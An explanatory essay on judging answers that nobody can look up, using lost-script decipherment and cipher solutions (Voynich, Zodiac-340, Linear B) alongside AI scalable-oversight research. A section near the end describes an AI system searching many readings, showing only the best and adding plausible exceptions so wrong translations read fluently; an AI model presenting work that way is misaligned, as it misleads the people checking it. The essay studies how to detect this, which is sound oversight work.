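# What counts as verification when AI answers questions no human can check

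## What does it mean to verify an answer that nobody can look up?

To verify an answer is to find out whether it is right without simply trusting whoever gave it. Most of the time there is a way to check. An examiner has a mark scheme, a chemist can repeat the measurement, and a doctor giving a second opinion has seen the disease before. But for some questions, nobody has written the answer down, and nobody knows the subject well enough to recognise the right answer. People now put such questions to AI systems, which give long, fluent answers that can read just as well when they are wrong.

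On 24 November 2026, Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced on X that he had deciphered the Indus script with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The script consists of short rows of signs carved on small stone seals some 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwest India. Scholars have tried to decipher it for about a century without success. According to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), Raj said that he and a collaborator could now read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions, and critics soon objected that his method had failed their own tests. Specialists cannot settle the matter by checking his readings against the correct ones, because nobody knows what the inscriptions mean.

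For two hundred years, people who study lost scripts and old ciphers have had to judge answers that nobody could look up. They have accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, and they have developed tests that catch at least some of the persuasive mistakes. It is much less clear how much those tests help when the answer comes from a system more capable than its judges.

### Four situations

The lack of an answer key covers several quite different situations, and a good deal depends on which one a question is in.

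Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In October 2026, Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* described how Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity firm, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of an enciphered military letter from 1809. The model solved it in six hours. Church did not believe the result at first, but he was persuaded because the solution is "mechanically testable", meaning anyone can apply the proposed key to the letter and see whether the result makes sense. He added that a wrong key has essentially no chance of producing sense, but this is true only if the text is long enough. Cryptographers call the minimum length the unicity distance. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step are another example of answers that are easy to check.

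It is not always obvious in advance that a question is of this kind. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects on which widely used digital signatures depend. Each curve was generated from a long arbitrary number, its seed, and the National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation. How the agency had picked them seemed to be a question for historians. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that Claude found the seeds were the output of an ordinary random number generator started from the clock time. The best earlier explanation, it recounts, was the mistaken story that an agency employee had scrambled a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". That story was plausible, with a named person and a remembered detail.

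The engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes how he rewrote the procedure as his own program to check this. Luck cannot explain the match. A seed is 160 bits long. The two years in question contain about 2^26 seconds, and the published seeds all appear within the first 2^13 candidates after a starting time. A searcher therefore has about 2^39 options, so the chance of hitting one given seed by accident is around 1 in 2^121. Valsorda still cannot explain why the agency published only about half of the seeds that pass every known criterion, but this gap does not weaken the check.

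A forecast can be checked only after the period it covers. If a model puts the chance of a drought next spring at 70%, we won't know until summer whether the drought came. That one outcome is weak evidence about whether 70% was right, but comparing a few hundred such forecasts with their outcomes gives a fair score of the model's forecasting.

There is no set date when we will learn whether a reading of a lost script is correct. The people who carved the inscriptions are dead, so all the evidence is indirect. For example, researchers can check whether the same sign values make sense of other inscriptions, or whether the reading fits what archaeologists have dug up. A lucky find could change this, but nobody can predict when one will happen.

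For some questions, no available evidence bears on the answer at all. The Phaistos Disk, a clay disk from Bronze Age Crete, has fewer than 250 signs and is the only text of its kind. Ferrara and Tamburini (2022), in *Advanced Techniques for the Decipherment of Ancient Scripts*, conclude that no decipherment is possible with so little material. People can still propose readings, and some might be right, but there is no second text to test them on.

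The same text can raise questions in more than one of these situations. The Beale ciphers are three sheets of numbers that supposedly lead to buried treasure in Virginia, and two of them remain unsolved. If somebody named the book that serves as the key to the first sheet, anyone could check by using it to decode the numbers. But the sheet may be a hoax with no key. Láng points out in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* that nobody can prove this, although recent statistical work suggests that it is a hoax. Searchers who find no key may simply have missed it. An AI system that declares a text meaningless therefore gives its judges much less to test than one that offers a key.

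### Supervising a system that knows more

AI researchers ran into this problem when training models. Developers train a model partly by scoring what it does and adjusting it towards whatever scores well, so somebody has to be able to do the scoring. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named this difficulty scalable oversight and treated it mostly as a shortage of resources for careful evaluation. Its example was a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants something like a room that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody has a few hours for every training run, so the robot learns from simpler signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and may learn to sweep the mess under the rug. People in this example can judge the room correctly, but they don't have time to do it very often.

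Six years later, the emphasis had moved from the expense of supervision to the supervisor's competence. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. This is the relevant sense for questions without an answer key, because extra time does not help an inspector who cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

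No model in 2022 was broadly better than people, so Bowman and colleagues needed a stand-in for one. They adapted a proposal called sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do but less than experts, who only mark the result at the end. In their experiment, people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering specialised exam questions or questions about a long story they had no time to read. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The result was encouraging, but the experimenters could measure it only because both sets of questions came with an answer key, which took the place of the experts.

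The problem is still open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the main approaches, such as giving the weaker overseer more computing power or having capable systems debate each other, and warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

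People can judge some answers without being able to look them up. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an attempt meets them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, but people can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can recognise a picture of a bus even though it is hard to specify what makes it one. The problem arises with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

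The word "systematically" matters in that definition because if judges made random mistakes, a developer could ask more judges and average their answers. When the judges all lean the same way, averaging only makes everyone more confident in the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues are writing about the safety of future AI systems, where researchers must decide how much laboratory tests reveal about behaviour in the world. Judging whether a reading of a lost script is right looks like a similar task, because the criteria are in dispute and scholars have often been confidently wrong.

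### Scripts, languages and keys

A script is a set of written signs, and a language is what people speak and may write down with those signs. Hundreds of languages use the Roman alphabet. Ferrara and Tamburini note that Greeks wrote their language in three scripts over the centuries: the syllabic script Linear B, then a Cypriot syllabary, then the Greek alphabet.

Decipherment means working out what the signs of an unread script stand for and, where the language is unknown as well, what the texts mean. How hard this is depends on what is missing, and scholars usually follow a classification that Gelb and Whiting published in 1975:

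| What is missing | Examples | What the decipherer faces |
|---|---|---|
| The script only | Ugaritic, Old Persian | Find sign values that turn the text into a language people already know |
| The language only | Sumerian, Hittite | Pronounce the words, then reconstruct what they mean |
| Both | Phaistos Disk, Cretan hieroglyphic | Find sign values with no known language to check them against |

*A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches* (Braović, Krstinić and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are no sharp boundaries between the categories. Scholars can know how to pronounce a language without understanding it well. They know the sounds of Etruscan letters and can read an inscription aloud, but they have barely reconstructed the grammar.

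Signs also differ in what they stand for. In an alphabet a sign stands for a consonant or a vowel, in a syllabary it stands for a syllable, and in scripts like Chinese or Maya many signs stand for whole words. The number of different signs can hint at the type of script. Braović and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that alphabets have at most 36 signs and pure syllabaries have between 40 and 90, while a script with hundreds or thousands must rely heavily on word signs. But counting signs takes judgement, because some look very similar. In Rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, specialists cannot agree which of the many similar signs are variants of one sign and which are separate.

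The corpus is the sum of all surviving texts in a script, and if it is too small, decipherment can be impossible. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B from roughly 3,000 inscriptions. Its undeciphered relatives from Crete and Cyprus have fewer than 2,000 (Linear A), about 500 (Cretan hieroglyphic) and fewer than 300 (Cypro-Minoan). The texts should also contain repetition and some grammar, so a long series of names on tombs and mirrors is of little help.

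The best help is a bilingual, an inscription with the same content in the unread script and a readable one, such as the Rosetta Stone. It helps less than people tend to imagine, because the two versions seldom match word for word. It mainly provides names, which scribes spell by sound instead of translating, and a few names can yield the first sign values. Ferrara and Tamburini add that a bilingual can later serve as a check on a decipherment reached by other means.

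The decipherer tries to use all this to build a key, the full set of sign values and rules that makes the unread text intelligible. A reading is the interpretation produced by applying a key to a text.

### Verification, confirmation and acceptance

Láng sorts ciphers and codes by how well an outsider can test their keys, which varies greatly. He reserves the word "verification" for claims of limited scope that a definite procedure can settle. The clearest case is a simple substitution cipher, where each symbol replaces one letter. Anyone can try the solver's key on a different passage and see whether it works, without trusting the solver or knowing how the solver found the key.

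For most other solutions, Láng prefers to speak of confirmation, which comes in degrees and can be reversed, as happened when Einstein overturned Newton's physics after two centuries of confirmation. Solutions to codes whose symbols stand for whole words can only be confirmed, because they can't be checked by whether they spell words correctly. Critics judge a proposed meaning by how well it fits the historical setting and the rest of the message, much of which the same solver has also guessed. Láng's hardest example is the Rohonc Codex, a manuscript that Gábor Tokai and Levente Király read as religious text in an artificial language. To judge their solution, a critic must first learn the vocabulary and odd grammar they propose, which means trusting them for a while to find out whether they deserve it. Láng thinks they do, but the check takes a long time and few people will ever do it.

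Acceptance by experts is a fact about a group of people, and it can follow verification closely or have little to do with it. In late 2020 David Oranchak and two collaborators announced a solution to a 340-character cipher from the Zodiac Killer, an American murderer who taunted the police with coded letters. Others tested it and got similar results, the FBI agreed, and by the following night hardly anyone doubted it. This acceptance was good evidence because it came from people who had run the test. In the nineteenth century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and Bowkis and colleagues use it as an example of how a whole field can agree on something with little evidence. Conversely, Láng notes that the profession sometimes rejects solutions that came out of systematic work, or accepts them only reluctantly.

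### Where the comparison is weak

Decipherers have advantages that somebody questioning an AI system may not have. The people who wrote in a lost script knew what they meant, so a right answer exists. They also wrote many texts under the same conventions, so a key worked out from one tablet can be tested on others. By contrast, nobody has ever known whether a new AI model will behave well once it has far more power than anyone has yet given it, and there may be no second case on which to test the reasoning.

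A mistaken reading of a seal also hurts nobody, and other decipherers have decades to correct it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers don't have this leeway, because a company might act on an overconfident assessment and release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. So a test that performs badly on ancient scripts probably deserves little trust on harder questions, and even one that performs well still needs to be tried elsewhere.

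Even decipherment may not have these advantages. National Geographic mentions a study that questions whether the Indus signs record a language and suggests they were closer to coats of arms or makers' marks. If that is correct, the carvers knew what the signs meant, but every attempt to read them as Tamil or Sanskrit is wrong.

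## How can a wrong reading look right?

In 1921 the American professor William Newbold announced that he could read the Voynich manuscript, an illustrated book in an unknown script. He believed that Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century English friar and scholar, had written it in cipher, and that the visible letters were a disguise. Under magnification, Newbold saw each pen stroke break up into tiny shorthand signs. He converted the signs into letters and rearranged them to get Latin. He also used a related method to find hidden messages in ordinary Latin texts that he attributed to Bacon, including a recipe for making copper and a story of a fight between knights and monks at Oxford.

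Ten years later Manly (1931), in *Roger Bacon and the Voynich MS*, explained that the shorthand signs Newbold had read as Latin were cracks in the ink. The scribe had used thick ink on rough vellum, and it had split as it dried. Newbold had already found the signs elusive, and admitted that he often found it "impossible to read the same text twice in exactly the same way".

The evidence against the messages Newbold found in the Latin texts was even stronger. He had obtained a satisfactory one from a string of letters in Bacon's supposed gunpowder recipe, but no surviving manuscript contains that string. Somebody apparently produced it by misreading distorted Greek letters for an edition of 1542, about 250 years after Bacon died. Newbold had drawn another message from twelve lines that name a different friar as their author. He also got a message from one document that he had copied so badly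 that many of the letters he deciphered were not in the original.

Manly had several versions of the Oxford story, all of which Newbold had read from the same passage. In an earlier version, the knights only grumble about the clergy at the end of the summer, while in a late one they arm themselves against the clergy. A third version differs from both. All three describe a conflict between knights and monks, but Manly took this to show only that Newbold still believed the passage was about one. He called the messages "the product of the subconsciousness of a twentieth-century scholar".

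Newbold could get these results without cheating because his system left him several options at every step, such as which cracks to read and what order to put the letters in, and he chose the ones that produced a sensible text. Choices like these are a solver's degrees of freedom. The more of them a solver has, the weaker the evidence a good fit provides that the reading is correct.

### How much text does a key need?

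Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, calculated how much text a solver needs to rule out a wrong key that produces readable text by chance. He published the result in 1949, though Diffie's (2015) *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* traces it to a confidential 1945 report. The calculation compares the number of keys a solver can try with how rarely a wrong key produces readable text.

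A simple substitution cipher in English has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10^26. Shannon measured such numbers in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so the key comes to log2(26!), or about 88.4 bits.

A wrong key turns the message into something like random letters, and random letters seldom look like English. A letter drawn at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits of information. In real English the earlier letters give away so much about the next one that it carries only about 1.5. The difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy of the language. Because of it, every additional letter cuts the share of random strings that happen to read as English by a factor of about nine. At the unicity distance, U, the redundancy of the whole text has used up the freedom in the key:

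U = H(K) / D = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

H(K) is the size of the key in bits and D is the redundancy per letter. A solver should expect to find wrong keys that give readable English if the text is much shorter than H(K)/D letters, but not if it is much longer. At 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key works is about 1 in 800 billion. Shannon's experience with real cryptograms agreed fairly well with the theory. With 20 letters it was usually easy to find several solutions, and with 30 there was nearly always only one.

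This holds for a solver who sticks to the key. If the key instead lists k possible letters for each sign, and the solver picks whichever one suits each time, every occurrence of a sign adds log2 k bits of freedom. These bits cancel part of the redundancy, and U becomes H(K) / (D − log2 k).

| Options at each sign (k) | Redundancy left per letter | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 bits | 28 |
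| 2 | 2.2 bits | 40 |
| 4 | 1.2 bits | 74 |
| 8 | 0.2 bits | 442 |
| 9 | 0.03 bits | about 2,900 |
| 10 | none | no length is enough |

If a solver has two or four options at each sign, a longer text can make up for the extra freedom. With more than nine options it can't, and a longer text instead produces more readable solutions. With ten options at each sign, a text of 100 signs has 10^100 possible readings under a single key, and around 5,000 of them will be readable English. A text of 200 signs will have more than 20 million readable ones.

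These figures are rough because they assume that every key is equally likely, that a wrong key produces random letters, and that the k options are independent and equally useful. They also assume that the language is English, that the scribe made no mistakes, and that redundancy is the same at every length, although very short texts have less of it. They leave out the larger key that results from listing several values for each sign. Most of these simplifications make the required length look shorter than it is. In *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, Shapiro suggests that cryptologists might ask for a text 50% longer than the unicity distance before calling a solution authenticated.

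People can easily misjudge how much freedom a method allows. Shapiro's example is a late sixteenth-century French dialogue published under a false name. The first letters of a fourteen-line poem at the front spell THOMAS SEBILLET. If the book had five such poems, and the name could run down either edge of the page, there would be ten places to look, and a real name in one of them could hardly be an accident. If the searcher could instead pick any of the first ten letters in each line, the rule would sound only a little looser, but there would be 10^14 ways to apply it, and the searcher should expect to find something readable by luck.

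Conversely, a very short text can be enough to confirm a reading if there are few possible keys. In about 1597, a reader of Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene* wrote eight enciphered letters in the margin. Shifting each letter twelve places along the 24-letter alphabet of the time gives "LO: LESTER", for Lord Leicester. Only 24 shifts are possible. Shapiro assumes that 10,000 of the 110 billion possible eight-letter strings are sensible messages, and puts the chance of finding one by accident at 1 in 458,000.

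### Running the method where it should fail

Most people who announce a solution never state their rules precisely enough for anyone to count the options. One way around this is a control, which means applying the same method to material where it should fail, such as a scrambled text or another author's work. If the method does equally well there, its success on the original is no evidence that the solution is right. Newbold's misprint and miscopied document were unintentional controls.

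Some people run a control and then ignore it. The scholar R. H. Winnick argued that Shakespeare had hidden the name of Henry Wriothesley, Earl of Southampton, in his sonnets. Three of their more than 2,100 lines contain every letter needed to spell WRIOTHESLEY twice. Winnick checked sonnets by other poets and found that such lines were about as common there. Shapiro recounts that he kept his theory anyway, arguing that the letters in Shakespeare's lines stood close together and that the three lines had special poetic significance. But he gave these reasons after he had found the lines, and someone who looks for such a reason will almost always find one.

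The best-known control of this kind concerns the Bible code. In 1994 the Israeli mathematician Eliyahu Rips and two colleagues reported that equally spaced letters in the Hebrew text of Genesis spell the names of rabbis who lived long after it was written. Láng gives the example of GENERALIZATION, in which every third letter spells NAZI. The journalist Michael Drosnin wrote several popular books based on this idea. He searched the Torah for a name, laid out the text so that the letters of the name formed a column, and looked for related words nearby. He said he had predicted the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin this way.

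The Torah contains about 300,000 letters. A four-letter word, such as Obama in Hebrew spelling, can start almost anywhere, and its letters can be any equal distance apart that fits, which gives around 15 billion possible positions. If the 22 Hebrew letters were equally common, a particular four-letter word would appear by chance about 64,000 times. The searcher can then choose the occurrence with the most interesting surroundings.

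Drosnin said he would take the criticism seriously if somebody found assassinations in *Moby Dick*. Láng describes how the mathematician Brendan McKay and his colleagues found them with their own program, even though English names are longer than Hebrew ones and so harder to find. Their results included Indira Gandhi, Abraham Lincoln, Martin Luther King, John F. Kennedy, and Leon Trotsky with the word "hammer" close by. They also found Princess Diana's name crossing those of her companion and her chauffeur. Drosnin's own chapter on the September 11 attacks turned out to contain a "prediction" of a terrorist attack in Bali.

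McKay's group showed that the method used to find messages in the Torah also finds them in a book where nobody believes God put any, so the group did not have to explain what was wrong with any particular message.

### What the Friedmans asked of a solution

William and Elizebeth Friedman, two American cryptologists, examined many claims like Winnick's in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957). TIME's *Education* reported when the book came out that scores of people had looked for coded messages showing that somebody else, usually the statesman Francis Bacon, had written Shakespeare's plays. The Friedmans asked what a genuine cipher solution has to look like, rather than arguing about who wrote the plays.

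*A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* summarises their criteria. The solution must be grammatical and meaningful in the supposed author's language, though it need not be true. The key must be unambiguous, with stated rules that can be applied precisely and inflexibly.

A persuasive false reading can meet the demands about sense, because its author has usually worked hard to make it sensible. The demands about the key are harder for it to meet. If a solver must read a sign the same way everywhere, a wrong value will keep producing nonsense in other passages, and the solver can't bend the rules to repair them.

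An Italian romance of 1499, the *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, contains a hidden message that passes verification. The decorated capitals at the start of its chapters, in order, spell a 38-letter Latin sentence meaning that Brother Francesco Colonna madly loved Polia. The reader takes the first letter of each chapter and has no other choices to make. Based on the frequency of first letters in the Latin Bible, the page puts the probability of getting just the first six letters by chance at about 1 in 100 million. Shapiro objects that such calculations consider only the message that was found, when many others would have pleased the searcher just as much. The objection is right, but it doesn't change the conclusion here. If Latin is about as redundant as English, 38 letters supply some 120 bits of evidence, and allowing for a thousand other places to look for a message would subtract only about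 ten.

### Two solutions to the same cipher

The Zodiac Killer's 340-character cipher shows what happens when a solution does need some exceptions. The cipher is homophonic, meaning that several of its 63 symbols can stand for the same letter. People proposed hundreds of solutions over 51 years, and many contained recognisable English. In 1986 Robert Graysmith published one that relied on rearranging letters. The FBI concluded that his solution was forced, and that any random selection of words could be arranged to look just as logical.

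In 2017 a television series presented a partial solution by Craig Bauer, a mathematician who edited the journal *Cryptologia*. It covers the first eight of the twenty rows and some of the last two. The text starts fluently, with "HERE IT IS I KILL BOTH NIGHT AND DAY", but gets stranger and ends with a misspelling of Richard Nixon's name. ScienceBlogs' *Here's the solution of the second Zodiac cryptogram* (2017) quotes with approval a reader who complained that the solution contained too many variables. Bauer had skipped some symbols and added letters, explaining only that this made the text more meaningful. Oranchak, who belonged to the programme's codebreaking team, has said that the producers cut the team's objections.

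The accepted solution of 2020 came out of a much larger search, which Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke (2024) describe in *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher*. They and others had counted how often pairs of symbols repeat. Pairs of neighbouring symbols repeat 25 times, not far above the average of 20 in randomly shuffled copies of the cipher, but pairs of symbols 19 places apart repeat 37 times. This suggested that the killer had rearranged the message as well as replacing its letters.

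Blake generated a long list of possible rearrangements, and Oranchak started running 655,088 of them through a program that searches for the best substitution key. One result contained the phrases "hope you are", "trying to catch me" and "the gas chamber" surrounded by gibberish. The solvers held these phrases fixed in the first nine rows, let the program search for the remaining letters, and got a nearly complete message. All 63 symbols occur in those rows, so this fixed the whole substitution key. The same key turned the next nine rows into broken but recognisable English.

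They then had to make some allowances. The killer had misplaced a symbol in row 15, which garbled words throughout that section. The words "LIFE IS" did not fit the rearrangement pattern, and where they belong in the message is still a matter of opinion. Some words in the last two rows run backwards. The text also contains misspellings such as "PARADICE", which the killer used elsewhere too. A strict reader of the Friedmans could object to all of these allowances.

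Von zur Gathen (2022), in *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher*, dealt with the exceptions by counting them. He treated each one as a choice the solvers might have made to force the text into English, and added it to the size of the key:

| What the solver could choose | Bits |
|---|---|
| A letter for each of the 63 symbols | 296 |
| How to divide the grid into sections | 15 |
| How to rearrange each section | 8 |
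| Up to 25 altered letters anywhere in the text | 244 |
| Total | 563 |

The solution needs only 21 altered letters, so this allowance is generous. Even so, von zur Gathen calculates a unicity distance of 152 symbols, assuming a redundancy of about 3.7 bits per symbol, and the cipher has 340 symbols. With the more cautious 3.2 bits from the earlier example, the distance would be 176, about half the cipher's length. If the substitution were the only choice, it would be 80. Allowing altered letters adds almost as much to the unicity distance as the whole substitution key does, which suggests how much more text a solver needs when attributing awkward passages to scribal error.

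Nobody can do the same calculation for Bauer's solution, because it has no stated rules to count. Láng's main complaint is that the solution covers too little text. How serious that is depends on how strictly Bauer worked. His first eight rows contain 136 symbols, and a strict homophonic substitution would need about 93. But if a solver may choose between just two letters each time a symbol occurs, the solution would need 135, and more if the solver may also skip or add letters.

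Some of the investigators' own clues turned out to be weaker than they had seemed. The grid contains two identical backwards-L shapes made of repeating symbols. When Oranchak shuffled the cipher, such a pair appeared only about once in 237,000 shuffles. This looked like strong evidence of a deliberate process, but the shapes have no known connection to how the killer rearranged the text. Oranchak and colleagues point out that a random shuffle would probably contain some other rare and striking pattern. A fair control therefore has to count every pattern the searchers would have found striking, and those are hard to list afterwards.

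### When nothing counts against a reading

Laid out in full, the ordering of ciphers that Láng proposes runs from solutions that are easy to test to solutions that are very hard to test:

| Kind of text | How others can test a solution |
|---|---|
| Substitution with one alphabet, or several in a fixed cycle | Apply the key to another passage |
| Homophonic substitution | Compare the length of the text with the unicity distance |
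| Rearranged letters | Easy if the rule accounts for every letter, very hard if the solver picks some and ignores the rest |
| Book cipher | Decode the numbers with the book the solver names; nobody can prove that no such book exists |
| Codes and artificial languages | Learn the proposed vocabulary and see whether it keeps working |

The order has little to do with how hard the ciphers are to break. A cipher with several alphabets may take a lot of effort to solve, but anyone can check the key once somebody has found it.

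In the extreme case, Láng imagines a solver who reads a text as a list of nouns with no grammar. Such a reading is almost impossible to disprove, because whatever noun the solver assigns to each group of signs, the result is a list of nouns. Another solver can assign different nouns and "prove" that the same text lists demons or alchemical substances. English rules out most strings of letters, so a wrong key usually fails, but any sequence of nouns is a valid list. In Shannon's terms, the redundancy D is zero, so no amount of text is enough to establish the right reading, even though the solver gives every sign a single fixed meaning.

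Very short texts have a similar problem. In 1970 the Zodiac Killer sent a letter with the words "My name is" followed by 13 symbols. People have proposed many thousands of solutions, and generally no one can show that any of them is wrong.

The Phaistos Disk looks more promising at first. It has 242 signs, 45 of them distinct, which suggests a syllabary, according to *Silent letters from the past* (Robinson, 2002). If the full script had 60 syllables, there would be about 2^232 ways to assign them to the 45 signs, so a reading would need only about one bit of redundancy per sign to be unique. A known language with strict spelling might well supply that much.

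But nobody knows the language of the disk, so a solver can choose one, reconstruct an early form of it, and decide how loosely the script spelled its words. Steven Fischer, who read the disk as an early form of Greek, made several such decisions. Michael Coe, a specialist in Maya writing, went through them in Times Higher Education's *Phallus and fallacy* (1998). Fischer assumed that the known sound values of Linear B also worked for the undeciphered Linear A, and that Linear A recorded Greek. He matched 18 signs on the disk with Linear A signs, although Coe could not see the resemblance. For other signs, he used the first sound of the Greek word for whatever the sign seemed to show. He ended up with a complete text, including lines like "Safeguard me, Idaians: I am sore afraid".

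The shortage of text is a stronger objection to the translation than Coe's, which was that it strained belief, because a strange translation can still be right. The Linear B tablets contain about 57,000 signs, so a wrong value for a sign would produce nonsense in hundreds of places. The disk has less than 1% as many. Elizabeth Barber, who wrote a book on archaeological decipherment in 1974, argues in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023) that a decipherment can't be proved or disproved without a certain minimum amount of text.

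### Counting an AI system's attempts

An AI system can generate thousands of candidate readings and present only the best. A person who sees only that reading cannot tell how many others the system tried. Arithmetically, a good fit can still count as evidence after a large search.

The search that cracked the Zodiac cipher used ordinary codebreaking software, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI model. Trying 655,088 rearrangements adds about 19 bits of freedom, and six more letters of English are enough to offset them. A trillion attempts would add 40 bits, which would take 12 to 13 letters to offset. A huge search therefore does little harm if every attempt follows fixed rules and somebody counts the attempts.

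Freedom to make exceptions within a reading is much more dangerous, because a longer text offers more chances to use it. A language model asked for a good translation may give a sign a different value "in this context", call an awkward word a place name, or treat a mark as decorative, and it can give a scholarly, plausible justification for each choice. If it has ten such options at every sign, it can produce fluent translations of a text of any length, so these translations are not evidence that the reading is correct.

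So anyone who judges an AI system's reading needs the record of the search as well as the result. The record should contain a log of attempts, including failures, that the software kept automatically, and the rules that the solver fixed before applying them to the rest of the corpus. Judges can then count the exceptions, as von zur Gathen did. The fluency of a reading matters little if it needs 150 exceptions for 300 signs.

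Controls are easier to run with an AI system than with a human scholar. Nobody could have asked Newbold to spend another two years on a fake manuscript, but a model can work through a scrambled corpus in the same way as the real one. The model should get the same instructions and number of attempts for both, and the judges should not know which corpus a translation came from. If they find the translations of scrambled texts just as convincing, their confidence in the original reading is not evidence that it is right.

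If the model does worse on the scrambled texts, the result is encouraging but harder to interpret, because scrambling destroys the repeated sequences in real inscriptions, and even a wrong reading can benefit from those. For example, if the same five signs open many seals, a solver can translate them as a title every time, and the reading will look consistent whatever the title is. It helps to add a control that keeps the inscriptions intact but changes the language. Somebody who reads the Indus signs as Sanskrit could have the model read them as Finnish, with equal effort. If the Finnish reading works as well, the repetitions explain why the Sanskrit one looked consistent.

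A reading can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. The unicity distance shows that no other key of the same kind is likely to give sense, assuming the solver has the right kind of key and the right language. Von zur Gathen considers the Zodiac solution correct beyond doubt, but he still invites anyone who disagrees to describe a different system precisely enough for him to calculate its unicity distance. Shapiro treats a claim that fails as uncertain rather than wrong, since historical context that the mathematics leaves out may support it, though he is harsher on methods that allow as much freedom as Winnick's.

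Many questions people ask AI systems have no formal key, so there is no H(K) to calculate. If somebody asks why people abandoned a Bronze Age city, the answer will be an argument about trade, drought and war, and nobody can say how many bits of freedom went into it. The questioner can still run a control by giving the system the same excavation report with an important finding reversed, so that harvests improve in the city's last decades when they really failed. If the system explains the abandonment just as smoothly, its first explanation depended little on the evidence.

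## What does a successful new prediction prove?

A novel prediction is a consequence of a reading, fixed before anyone has seen the evidence for it. One example is the sense that a decipherment key gives to a newly excavated text. Michael Ventris, the English architect who deciphered the Linear B script, thought every decipherment should end with a decisive check, "preferably with the aid of virgin material" (quoted in Robinson), to rule out fantasy, coincidence and circular reasoning. His own decipherment received such a check ten months after he announced it.

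### How Ventris found his sign values

Archaeologists began finding clay tablets written in Linear B at Knossos in Crete in 1900 and at Pylos on the Greek mainland in 1939. The script has about 89 signs, which suggests that each sign stands for a syllable, and the numerals and small pictures showed that the tablets were lists of people, animals and goods. Hardly anyone thought the language was Greek. Chadwick (1970), in *The Decipherment of Linear B*, quotes an article that Ventris published at eighteen, which dismissed the Greek theory as "a deliberate disregard for historical plausibility". Ventris thought the language was related to Etruscan, and he held that view until 1952.

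The American scholar Alice Kober made the first real progress in the 1940s. She found groups of words that began with the same signs and ended differently, and concluded that the language changed its word endings to express grammar, as Latin does. Even a person who can't pronounce the signs can use such changes to guess which ones share a sound. In Latin, "master" is *dominus* and "of the master" is *domini*. A syllabary would write the ends of these words with a sign for *nu* and a sign for *ni*. Somebody who saw the two signs alternate could guess that they share a consonant, because the stem of the word stays the same. Changes of gender show which signs share a vowel. If *dominus* and *servus* become *domina* and *serva*, the two masculine endings share one vowel and the two feminine endings share another.

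Ventris listed 159 words from Pylos that seemed to change in this way, and added cases where scribes had spelled a word in two ways or corrected a sign. He arranged the signs in a grid, in which each row shared a consonant and each column a vowel, without knowing which consonants or vowels they were. By September 1951 the grid had fifteen consonant rows and five vowel columns. Here is a corner of a later version, with the numbers that scholars use for the signs and the sounds that Ventris eventually gave them:

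| | Vowel *i* | Vowel *o* | Vowel *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant *n* | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| Consonant *s* | 41 | 12 | 31 |

The grid left Ventris little room to choose sound values that suited him. If he decided that sign 06 was *na*, signs 30 and 52 also had to begin with *n* wherever they occurred.

On 1 June 1952 Ventris tried assigning sounds to some of the signs. He suspected that some of Kober's word groups were the names of Cretan towns, because they headed lists of very different goods and often came in a fixed order. He took sign 08 to be *a*, since it began so many words, and he borrowed *na* for 06 and *ti* for 37 from similar signs in a later script from Cyprus. On his grid, these values made sign 30 *ni*. The harbour town of Amnisos, which Homer mentions, would be spelled *a-mi-ni-so*, so Ventris looked for a word starting with 08 and with 30 third. The only one in the tablets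 was 08-73-30-12. This made 12 *so* and gave its whole column the vowel *o*, which made 52 *no*. Another common name, 70-52-12, now read *?o-no-so*. Only the first consonant was left to guess, and *k* gave *ko-no-so*, or Knossos.

Then he found words that weren't names. The word before totals became *to-so*, like the Greek for "so much". The words for boys and girls, which another scholar had identified in 1927 from their position in the lists, became *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*. The classical Greek for "boy" is *koros*, but philologists had already worked out that it must once have been *korwos*.

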